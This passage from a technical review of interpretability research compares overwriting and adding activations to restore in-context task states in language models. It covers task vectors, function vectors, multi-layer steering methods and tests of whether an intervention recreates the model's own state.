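With $t=0$ nothing changes. With $t=1$ the result is $\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$, an overwrite that preserves only the old activation's length. Values in between have the same effect as adding a multiple of $v$ and then restoring the original length. If $h$ and $v$ are at right angles, $t=0.5$ gives each direction a weight of 0.71, the same as adding a vector along $v$ that is as long as $h$ and rescaling the sum. Apart from the length of the result, adding and overwriting therefore differ here only in the value of $t$.

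The main results use $t=1$, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the chain-of-thought activations that gave the correct answer when written into the answer-only prompt. They then subtracted half the average of those that failed. The table shows mean accuracy over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Intervention on the answer-only prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
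|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 52% |
| Rotation to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation to the average of its failed activations | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation to one direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

The first rotation did even better than written reasoning, which reached 69% and 77%. But the experimenters needed the correct answers to sort the activations, so the direction may contain information about the answer itself. Few layers remain after the rotation, so it probably has much of its effect through the first words the model writes. With the rotation, Llama wrote only three tokens per question on Boolean expressions but 39 on the mathematics problems, including intermediate steps.

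Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, although task vectors still work when averaged over queries. The successful rotations therefore transferred mostly question-specific information, not a task state in the sense of Hendel and colleagues.

The failed rotation shows that an overwrite can greatly reduce accuracy. Without intervention, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, but after the overwrite they no longer answered most of those correctly. Part of the drop comes from how the activations were selected, because the inserted average was taken over activations that had already produced wrong answers.

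The task-level rotation is better evidence of what overwriting loses. It gave the last token's activation the same direction for every question in a task, with almost no layers left to retrieve the question again, yet accuracy hardly fell. Guessing accounts for part of this, since some tasks have only two possible answers. Longer outputs may also have helped, since Llama wrote eight tokens on average instead of one. Each new token passes through all the layers and can attend to the question, so the model can recompute what the overwrite erased, except in tasks like counting colours, where the answer is a single number word.

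### Isolating the write

None of these studies shows whether adding to the old activation restores a task state better than overwriting it. The chain-of-thought experiments compare the two operations most directly, but the vectors that worked in them depend on the question. The comparisons on simple tasks change both the vector and the operation, so they don't isolate the effect of the operation.

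A fairer test can start from Nadaf's two averages at one layer, $\bar s$ over prompts with examples and $\bar h$ over prompts without them, and compare these two operations:

$$\text{overwriting with } \bar s:\quad h' = \bar s$$

$$\text{adding } \bar s-\bar h:\quad h' = \bar s + (h-\bar h).$$

Both results contain the full average activation from the source runs. They differ only by $h-\bar h$, the difference between this receiving run's activation and the average over receiving runs. If overwriting at that layer erases useful information about the query or a partial result, that information must be in $h-\bar h$.

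In the invented example of counting colours, overwriting gives $(4,1,0,6)$ and adding gives $(4,5,2,6)$, which differ only in the query and the partial count.

A weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 covers the cases in between:

$$h' = \bar s + \kappa\,(h-\bar h).$$

This method keeps the average source activation at full weight for every $\kappa$, whereas blending the old and new activations weakens the task signal as it keeps more of the old one. Normalisation can still reduce the average source activation's share a little if $h-\bar h$ is long, so the lengths are worth reporting.

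An experimenter would use the same layer for both operations and report results for every layer, because choosing the best layer separately for each operation would bring back the old confound. If accuracy on the counting tasks rises with $\kappa$, the old activation contained something that later layers could use but not easily recover. If accuracy doesn't change, either the old activation contained nothing useful or attention could replace what was lost. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the old activation interferes, for instance because it contains a wrong guess at the task.

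A rise could also occur because the later layers work better with activations that vary naturally than with one fixed average, regardless of what information the variation carries. Adding the deviation $h-\bar h$ from a different query would test this. If it helps as much as the query's own deviation, the benefit does not come from preserved information about the query.

For bare lists of words, the earlier argument about the receiving run predicts little difference, since a model without a task has no reason to have started counting. Prompts that name the task should be more sensitive. Until someone runs such a comparison on the tasks that overwriting fails to restore, the published results look like this:

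| Study | Models | Vector | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Task vector | Overwriting | 12 of 14 tasks restored well, under half of the accuracy on two counting tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Function vector | Adding | No restoration |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B to 14B | Task vector | Overwriting | Under half of the accuracy on four tasks, including English to French |
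| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B to 14B | Function vector | Adding | Similar pattern, hard tasks still hard |
| Loos | Gemma 3, 270M to 4B | Task vector | Overwriting at the middle layer | 74 to 115% recovered on language tasks, 15 to 28% on algorithmic ones |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 models, 1.5B to 70B | Task vector | Overwriting | Over half of the accuracy recovered in 69% of combinations |
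| Da Silva and colleagues | 36 models, 1.5B to 70B | Function vector | Adding | Over half recovered in 47% of combinations by default, 76% after a search |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, 7B to 9B | Difference of average activations | Adding, to prompts that name the task | From 3% to 100% accuracy, depending on task and model |
| Brumley and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Function vector and in-context vector | Adding, at one layer and at all layers | Function vectors better on word tasks, in-context vectors on style and sentiment |
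| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | One chain-of-thought activation, same question | Overwriting | 20 to 34% success on average, depending on model and depth |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Direction from chain-of-thought activations | Overwriting the direction, keeping the length | 85 to 86% accuracy with a direction per question, no gain with one per task |

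## Writing to several layers or tokens

Overwriting and adding fail on many of the same tasks, so the choice between them may matter less than the number of places an experimenter writes to. If the model keeps a task state in several places, neither operation can restore it with a single write. Li and colleagues considered this, among other explanations, for the results on the counting tasks.

A model can spread a task state over eight tokens as eight copies or as eight different parts. If each token holds a copy, moving any one copy restores the task, and erasing seven does no damage. A single write restores only a fraction of the state if the tokens hold different parts, and each erasure lowers accuracy, so only this second arrangement would explain why single writes fail.

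### One vector for each example

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, proposed that the task state is divided when the rule emerges only from several examples. They tested more models in a later version, *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In their main task, the model sees examples such as "cat is 0. monkeys is 1." and should answer 0 for strings of up to five characters and 1 for longer ones. These two examples place the boundary between three and seven characters, but a single example can limit it from only one side. By contrast, "China is Beijing" is nearly enough to identify the task of naming capitals. With one example, LLaMA-7B got 68% of capitals right but only 37% of the simplest strings.

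To find out where the information from the examples is stored, Zheng and colleagues zeroed the activations of the examples' answer tokens. Accuracy on the capitals task held up until they had zeroed all of them, while accuracy on the string-length task fell gradually as they zeroed more. We would expect this if each answer token held a copy of the capitals task but a different part of the string-length rule.

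They then tried to move the parts. The source prompt had $J$ examples, and the receiving prompt had $J$ different examples with random answers. With $a_j$ for the position of the $j$-th answer and $s$ for activations from the source run, they made $J$ overwrites at one layer:

$$h_\ell^{(a_j)} \leftarrow s_\ell^{(a_j)}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,J.$$

The last token received no write, so it had to collect the rule from the answer tokens through attention. For comparison, they also wrote a task vector into the last token of a prompt without examples. These are some of the results on LLaMA-7B, at the best layer for each method:

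| Task | Examples in the prompt | Task vector, one prompt | Task vector, averaged | Answer-token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of strings of "a" and "b" | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% |
| Length of strings of mixed letters | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Whether a digit is at least 5 | 69% | 63% | 57% | 65% |
| Capital of a country | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% |
| Religion of a person | 87% | 49% | 71% | 80% |

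Guessing between 0 and 1 gives 50% accuracy. On strings of mixed letters, the examples raised accuracy 30 points above this level, the answer-token vectors raised it 15 points, and the task vectors raised it 5 or 6. The extra writes helped on these strings but restored only half of the examples' gain. On the simpler strings, the averaged task vector did nearly as well as the answer-token vectors.

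The advantage also varies between models. On Vicuna-7B, the averaged task vector reached 80% at comparing the two coordinates of a point, while the answer-token vectors and eight examples in the prompt each gave 57%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither method works consistently and that they don't know why.

The methods differ in their prompts as well as in the number of writes. The random answers in the receiving prompt show the model that it should reply with 0 or 1, while the task vector goes into a prompt without this hint. When the task vector failed, the model often produced some other token, which counted as an error. Part of the failure may therefore lie in the form of the answer rather than in applying the rule. Writing the task vector into the prompt with random answers would remove this difference.

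Zheng and colleagues also averaged the answer-token vectors within a prompt and wrote the average into every answer position. Accuracy usually fell, which they took as more evidence that the vectors hold different information. But accuracy on the capitals task fell to zero, even though the erasure test suggests that each answer token alone holds enough information for that task. An average of the activations at "Beijing" and "Tokyo" may be unlike anything the later layers can use, so the test is weak evidence about how the model divides the rule.

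The length task does not require a divided state, because its rule is a single number, about 5.5, which one vector could easily hold. If the last token does not receive that number, the reason must be how the model solves the task. The model may never compute a boundary, and may instead compare the query with each example and give the answer of the most similar ones. The task state would then consist of the examples themselves, and condensing them into one vector would discard information the comparison needs.

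One experiment by Zheng and colleagues seems to count against this. When they removed information about string length from the answer tokens at about layer 13 or later, accuracy hardly fell. They concluded that those tokens hold a more abstract form of the rule by that layer. However, patching the answer tokens worked best at layers 6 to 10, so the last token may already have collected the lengths before layer 13.

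### What a single vector can express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical reason why one vector may be too little. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single example, blended from the original ones. To develop the idea, they analysed simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax. These models see pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$ and have to apply the unknown matrix $W$ to a new $x$. In its basic form, the best one-layer model of this kind estimates $W$, up to a constant factor, as

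$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Each example contributes one term to the estimate. A task vector replaces them all with one blended pair, $x_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $y_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, so only one term remains:

$$W' = y_{\mathrm{tv}}\, x_{\mathrm{tv}}^{\top}, \qquad W'x = (x_{\mathrm{tv}}^{\top} x)\, y_{\mathrm{tv}}.$$

The output is always a multiple of $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$, and the query can change only its length and sign. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

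Dong and colleagues apply this to tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". The matrix would have to satisfy $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$. Since both results are multiples of the same vector, $x = cy$ for some number $c$, and therefore

$$y = W'x = cW'y = cx = c^2 y .$$

So $c$ is either 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can perform the swap only if $x$ and $y$ are equal or exact opposites.

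They then tried such tasks on LLaMA-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Task vector | Task vector, each direction as its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap upper and lower case | 100% | 55% | 91% and 99% |
| English to Spanish and back | 64% | 43% | 88% and 75% |
| Singular to plural and back | 76% | 51% | 78% and 89% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% | |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% | |

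The contrast is clearest on the case task, because the model solves it perfectly when given examples. With the task vector, it usually gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms remained easy. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating a copied letter as $x=y$ and an antonym as $x=-y$.

Taken literally, though, the argument would also rule out tasks that task vectors restore well, such as naming a country's capital. A rank-one matrix can't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the vectors for the two cities are multiples of each other. A language model has learned the capitals in training and needs the examples only to identify the task, while the simplified model has to work out the whole mapping from the examples. The rank of the matrix therefore can't fully explain why one kind of task transfers and the other doesn't.

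The dummy query may be a simpler explanation. If it is a lowercase "d", the last token of the source prompt may already hold "change to uppercase" rather than the more general "swap the case" at the layer where the experimenter records it. The vector would then work on lowercase queries and fail on uppercase ones, giving about 50% accuracy overall. Grouping the errors by the case of the dummy would test this. If this explanation is right, the last token never held the missing part of the state in that run, and vectors from a lowercase dummy and an uppercase dummy should fail on opposite halves of the queries.

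The comparison of a task vector to a single example also fits language models only loosely. On tasks such as plurals and verb forms, Llama-13B reached 85% with a task vector and 56% with one real example in the prompt. A blended example would have to be much more informative than a real one to reach 85%.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether more vectors help. They took prompts that contained $N$ examples and so had $N+1$ arrows, and replaced the activation of every arrow with a task vector. Each vector came from a separate prompt with ten examples. With four examples in the receiving prompt, Llama-13B gave these results:

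| Tasks | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all five arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way tasks | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| All tasks | 81.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The four additional vectors raised accuracy by two points on the two-way tasks and by one point overall. This is weak support for a divided state, but the test could hardly have shown a large effect. The prompt already contained real examples, so there was little to restore. The arrows may also be the wrong place to write. Dong and colleagues found that in LLaMA-7B, just before the layer where a task vector works best, the last arrow draws mainly on the answer tokens. Zheng and colleagues wrote to those tokens and saw larger gains on some tasks.

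### A new state for each part of an answer

A task state can also be spread across an answer. Li and colleagues tested prompts that combine different tasks, such as "upper, Greece, artists", whose correct answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". The model has to give an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation, but a task vector taken from the last colon supports only the antonym.

To see where the later subtasks are, they overwrote the activation at the comma before the next part of the answer. When the new activation came from the colon of a prompt with eight examples, the next output was correct in at most 0.4% of cases on every model. When it came from the corresponding comma in such a prompt, accuracy rose to 30–46% on Gemma 3 and 20–29% on Qwen3. Accuracy on any outputs after that was still at most 1.6%.

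So the model seems to form each subtask's state just before using it, and the activations at the colon don't contain a plan for the whole answer that a single write could transfer. They may contain a trace of one, since the vector for antonyms alone differs slightly from the vector for antonyms at the start of a chain. But Li and colleagues note that this difference may come partly from the vocabulary of the later subtasks.

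Accuracy at the comma remained below that of task vectors on single tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs information from both the colon and the comma, but they report no run that restored both. Such a run would test whether the state for one subtask is divided between the two tokens.

These results are about a sequence of states, each of which may fit into one vector. An experimenter could restore a long answer by writing a new vector at each boundary. The results can't explain the failures on counting, because the answer there is a single word and the model has no later boundary at which to form another state.

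### Writing at every layer

Additions at different layers accumulate, but overwriting a token's whole activation erases what writes at earlier layers produced at that token. If an experimenter overwrites the last token's activation after layer 8 and again after layer 14, the first write has no effect on a one-word answer. Methods that write at many layers avoid this by adding vectors or by changing what each layer contributes to the residual stream.

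Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, chose the second approach. They run the model on each example separately and record the outputs of attention and the MLP at the example's last token, in every layer. Averaging over the examples gives $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$. When the model processes a query, they mix these averages with its own outputs, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$, at every token:

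$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \left(\lambda^a_\ell \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell a_\ell\right) + \left(\lambda^m_\ell \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell m_\ell\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this adds a vector to the component's output, and with $\beta = 0$ it replaces that output. The method always keeps $h_{\ell-1}$, the sum from earlier layers. The coefficients may also be negative, which subtracts the averaged outputs.

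Each layer has four coefficients, for a total of 128 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Li, Xu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the coefficients by gradient descent to raise the probability of the right labels on the same examples. Training takes one or two minutes on a single GPU.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, extended the function vector. Instead of selecting a few heads, they use all of them, give each one a trained weight $\omega_{\ell j}$, and add a separate vector at every layer:

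$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_\ell .$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is a head's average output, as in a function vector. Each layer's vector contains only the outputs of that layer's heads, so no head's output enters the residual stream earlier than in an ordinary run. For GPT-J, the method trains 448 weights and again leaves the model unchanged. The training prompts have shuffled labels, so the vectors must supply the task that the examples no longer show.

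Both methods did better than a task vector at a single layer. The table gives average accuracy without examples in the prompt, except in the last row. The Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama 2, nine classification tasks | GPT-J, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58% | 3% |
| Function vector | | 24% |
| Task vector | 66% | 26% |
| In-context vector | 64% | 31% |
| Trained coefficients or weights, all layers | 75% | 41% |
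| Examples in the prompt | 76% | |

On Llama 2, the trained method closed 93% of the performance gap between the query alone and the prompt with examples, while the task vector closed 44%. One task, judging whether a sentence is subjective, inflates the 93% because the trained method scored 74% on it and the prompt with examples scored 53%. Without that task, the trained method closed 80% of the gap and the task vector closed 40%.

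These methods also copy more numbers than a task vector contains. In the Llama 2 model, a task vector has 4,096 numbers, while the averages that Li, Xu and colleagues store have 262,144. A success is less informative when more is copied. At the extreme, copying all the keys and values for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 262 million numbers. The averages are about a thousandth of that size, so they are still a substantial compression.

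### More places or more training

The trained methods differ from a task vector in the number of places they write to, the content of the vectors and the use of training. Li, Xu and colleagues varied several features of their own method, which helps to separate these effects. Each row shows average accuracy on the nine tasks:

| Version of the method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers, all tokens | 75.1% |
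| All layers, last token only | 66.8% |
| All layers, first token only | 62.1% |
| First third of the layers, all tokens | 58.2% |
| Middle third, all tokens | 64.1% |
| Last third, all tokens | 64.0% |
| All layers, all tokens, plain addition with positive strength | 63.6% |

Writing to the last token alone gave 66.8%, almost the same as a task vector at one layer, even though this version wrote to every layer and trained its coefficients. So most of the improvement over task vectors depended on also writing to the query's other tokens, probably because only a write to those tokens can change how the model processes the words of the query.

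Writing to any one third of the layers also worked far less well than the full method. But plain addition at all layers and tokens reached only 63.6% accuracy, slightly less than a single task vector. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when the method could weight the model's own outputs against the averages and rescale the result, and to 75.1% with unrestricted coefficients. Reducing some of the model's own contributions may therefore help. However, the unrestricted version can also subtract the averages and has twice as many coefficients as plain addition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this reduction.

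Li, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they computed the averages from examples with random labels, but the method stopped working properly when they used random labels to train the coefficients. The information about which sentence goes with which label therefore seems to enter mainly through the trained coefficients, whereas in a task vector it can come only from the source run.

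LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights, reached 73% with the same examples and no vectors from a source run, so training alone can reach about 75%. The averages do matter, because replacing them with random noise reduced accuracy to 35%. A more informative control would remove the averages by setting every $\lambda$ to zero and train only the $\beta$ coefficients. Any accuracy this version gained could not come from a transferred state.

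For GPT-J, the in-context vector uses more layers than the task vector but no gradient training. It scored 5 points higher, and the trained weights added another 10. This suggests that training contributes more to the gain than the extra layers do, though the comparison is rough because the in-context vector also differs in content. The result fits Todd and colleagues' finding that spreading a function vector over its heads' own layers brought no general improvement.

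Saglam and colleagues also used much more data, collecting 10,000 samples for each task and training for about 120,000 steps, while Hendel and colleagues took their task vectors from a prompt with a few examples. Weights trained on that much data can favour heads that promote frequent answers or suppress a tendency the model shows with the zero-shot prompt. These effects would raise accuracy even if the model never used them when learning the task from examples.

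Saglam and colleagues argue that their method is not a form of fine-tuning. As evidence, they cite a small GPT-2 model that estimates mathematical functions from examples and fails on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Their method repaired much of this failure with 96 trained weights, while LoRA brought no notable improvement with about 196,000. The result shows that the number of trained parameters is not what matters. But this model still had the examples in its prompt, and it failed because it had never learned to handle positions so far along. Repairing that failure is a different problem from supplying a task state when the prompt has no examples.

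None of these studies tried the multi-layer methods on the counting tasks that led Li and colleagues to suggest them. The untrained difference $\bar s - \bar h$, between average activations with and without examples, would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could add it at the last token of "snake, gold, indigo" in one layer, then in several layers, and then at the three words as well, using a separate difference for each position. If accuracy rose only in the last condition, the task state would have to be present while the model processes the list. Adding the differences from another list task at the same positions and layers would show whether the gain was specific to counting.

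## Testing whether the model's own state was restored

Writing to more layers and tokens could raise accuracy on the counting tasks without recreating the state that the model forms from examples. Whether such a write counts as a restoration depends on which of four standards it has to meet:

1. The model gives the right answer.
2. The model gives every possible answer the same probability as it does with the examples in the prompt.
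3. The activation after the write resembles the one that the model computes from the examples.
4. The later layers use the written value as a state, so the answer changes correctly when the later input changes.

An intervention can meet all but the last of these criteria without restoring the task state. For example, a matched patch after the final layer produces the right answer with the right probabilities, and the patched activation is identical to the natural one. But no layers remain to use it, so the patch supplies a finished prediction rather than a task state.

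### Answers and their probabilities

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Suppose a model with examples in its prompt continues "up" with "down" at 60%, "below" at 30% and other words at 10%. After a write, the same model gives 96%, 2% and 2%. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions reveals the mismatch:

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)} .$$

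Here $p$ is the distribution with examples in the prompt, and $p'$ is the distribution after the write. In this invented case $D$ is 0.69; it would be 0 if the distributions matched. Some divergence is normal, because two prompts with different examples of the same task also give different probabilities. The divergence between two such prompts is a reasonable baseline for $D$.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* used a similar measure to find out which of four known prediction methods a small transformer was following. Two methods can rank the same next item first but give it different probabilities, so comparing only the top predictions could miss the difference.

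### Natural and unnatural activations

Overwriting an activation with a single one from another run inserts a vector that the model itself computed, but adding a vector can produce an activation that no prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common methods, one of which shifts activations by a difference of averages. With all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

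An edited activation can fall outside the set of natural activations even when each of its parts is ordinary. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and take two of them, $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

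An edit that moves activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless. If the edited activation is $h+v$, where $v$ is the unnatural part, and the next weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, so $v$ doesn't change the result. Otherwise, the edit can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary prompts, and this pathway may happen to produce the expected answer.

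*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The experimenters added extra pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they affected the output only when an intervention activated them. The experimenters could tell which successful interventions had relied on the pathways by disabling them.

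The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", successful edits that relied on a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

A test of the later layers worked better. It restricts each MLP neuron in those layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, more of the preference disappeared for a success through the wrong mechanism than for a genuine one in 82 to 100% of comparisons (chance is 50%). The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

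In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. The experimenters optimised that intervention but barred it from using the directions that normally carry the information, so successes from a plain overwrite may depend on such activity much less often.

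Checking the middle layers with the logit lens also can't show whether the model's own state was restored. Nadaf found that adding a vector sometimes greatly changed which answers the logit lens could read from Mistral's middle layers. On Llama and Gemma, these answers barely changed for some tasks where the vector worked just as well.

### A value that the model continues from

Shih and colleagues set up a case where they already knew how a model should use a written value. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight states. Each state combines one of four positions with a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves were made, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track it. The model writes out the state after every move.

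The experimenters then flipped the bit inside the model without changing the text. At layer 12 of 28, at the token that states the current bit, they made this addition:

$$h' = h + \Pi\,(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations for the two states. The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584 dimensions. If the model uses the edited bit as its state, it should apply the next move to the new state and write the result.

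The scores cover only cases in which the old and new states lead to different next bits. The model continued from the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the bit, $Q_8$, and in 91% under another, $D_8$. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the chosen one, it did so in about 2% of cases. Overwriting the whole activation with $\mu_{\text{new}}$ had no stronger effect than the small addition, so editing the 16 dimensions was enough at this token.

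Two controls show that the edit gave the model a state, not an answer. In the first, the experimenters kept the edited state but changed the next move, and the model's next bit changed with it. In the second, they inserted an activation from a real run in which a different move followed the new state, so copying that run's continuation would give the wrong bit. This conflicting move serves the same purpose as a dummy query. The model followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of cases on $Q_8$ and 90% on $D_8$.

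Two comparison models, one without fine-tuning and one trained to write only the final state, stayed at chance. A decoder could read the bit perfectly from the edited token in all three models, because the token gives the bit's value, but only the model trained to write out its states used the edited value. The result was similar in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94%.

The edit's effect also lasted beyond one step. When the Qwen model wrote the whole sequence of states itself, its final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases on $Q_8$ and 85% on $D_8$. These figures include only sequences that were correct up to the edit, which were 46% of all sequences on $Q_8$ and 77% on $D_8$.

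On $Q_8$, the later layers used the bit mainly through one attention connection at layer 22, and blocking it removed 94% of the edit's effect. On $D_8$, they used several connections. The strongest accounted for only 24% of the effect, and blocking four together removed 69%. A state can therefore fit into one or two dimensions at one token even when several later components use it.

Task states learned from examples have no such update rule, but the query can take the place of the next move. If a vector from one dummy query gives right answers on many real queries, it meets a basic form of this standard, because each answer depends on both the vector and the query. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) describes a broader test, in which the model forms a state before it is told whether to query, compare, verify, execute or compose. Two states count as the same if they lead to the same responses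 in all these operations.

For antonyms, an experimenter could check whether the model can both produce "down" and judge "up → down" to be correct. The model would also have to pass this check with the examples in its prompt. Otherwise, a failure after the write wouldn't show that the write had failed to restore the task state.

In the $Q_8$ model, Shih and colleagues also found that two different writes can give similar results. A function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two writes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit.

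### Natural and oversized writes on word tasks

Shih and colleagues then tested whether function vectors recreate natural activations on ordinary word tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each model received 64 new prompts, each with ten shuffled examples. Every prompt had a source run with the same query and examples, correctly paired.

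The experimenters measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this increase by the increase from a reference patch, which overwrites the last token's activation with the source run's at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The chosen layer was layer 7 of 28 in Qwen and layer 8 of 32 in Llama.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
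|---|---|---|
| Matched patch at the chosen and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Matched patch at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
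| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the source and receiving activations for the same query. At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so neither vector recreated the source run's activation at the layer where it was written. These ratios don't show how much of the old activation remained.

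The reference patch also overwrites the last layer, so it copies the source run's prediction for the first token of the answer, and would do so even if no earlier activation held a task state. Its success is therefore not evidence that a multi-layer write restores a task, though it is still a useful measure of the gap between the two runs.

Lost query information can't explain why the single matched patch failed, because both runs had the same query. Overwriting the activation instead of adding to it can't explain the failure either, since adding the natural change would have produced the same activation.

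A more likely reason is that the matched patch was applied at too early a layer. The experimenters chose layers 7 and 8, where function vectors worked well, but the heads that supply those vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. The patch therefore copied a last-token activation that did not yet include those heads' output. Consistent with this, even a greatly enlarged natural change had no positive effect on Llama. A matched patch at a later layer might have worked, but it would have been more likely to carry the answer itself.

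The experiment covers only the layer it writes to, so the steered model may still have reached something like a natural task state at a later layer. One could test this by comparing the last token's activations in the steered and source runs at every later layer.

Compared with controls of equal length, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped on Llama. On Qwen, the vector for another task did at least as well as the right one, so the right vector's effect there can't be due to the past-tense task alone.

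The scoring may explain part of this difference. The wrong answer always came from the same task's outputs, so on the past-tense task the model might have to choose between "walked" and "sang" after "walk". Any vector that strengthens the query's influence would favour "walked", whether or not it encodes the task. That would often not be enough to choose between two Spanish words, because the right one often looks nothing like the query. Shih and colleagues point out that model, task, layer and strength all varied together, so the result doesn't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

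They also tested whether the model turns the added vector into a task state of its own. They added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had written. Of the 14 vectors they tested on four word tasks, none kept its task-specific effect when they subtracted it early. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract the vector.

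This shows that the model did not quickly copy the task into another form, but the vector could still have been like a task state. A natural state can remain in the residual stream for many layers before a later component uses it, and subtracting it before then would also destroy its effect. In the model trained on states, for instance, the edit was at layer 12 and the main connection that used it was at layer 22.

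In another control, the prompt specified which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Without a vector, Qwen followed this assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. Swapping the labels did not reverse the vector's effect, so the vector was not a general signal for the correct answer.

### Tool choice across the layers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, also show how much the outcome of an overwrite depends on the layer. They studied models that answer a request by calling one of several tools, such as a weather service or a translator. They took two requests of equal length that need different tools and recorded the difference $\delta$ between the last token's activations in the two runs. Adding all of $\delta$ to the first run therefore overwrites its last-token activation with the second run's.

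They then split $\delta$ into two parts. One lies along the steering direction, which is the difference between the average activations for the two tools, computed from other requests. The other part is whatever remains. The table gives the share of the gap between the tools' first-token scores that each addition closed:

| Model | Depth | All of $\delta$ | Part along the steering direction | Remaining part |
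|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% | −2% | −2% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 76% | 35% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 87% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60% | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 70% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 72% | 50% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 83% | 61% | 27% |

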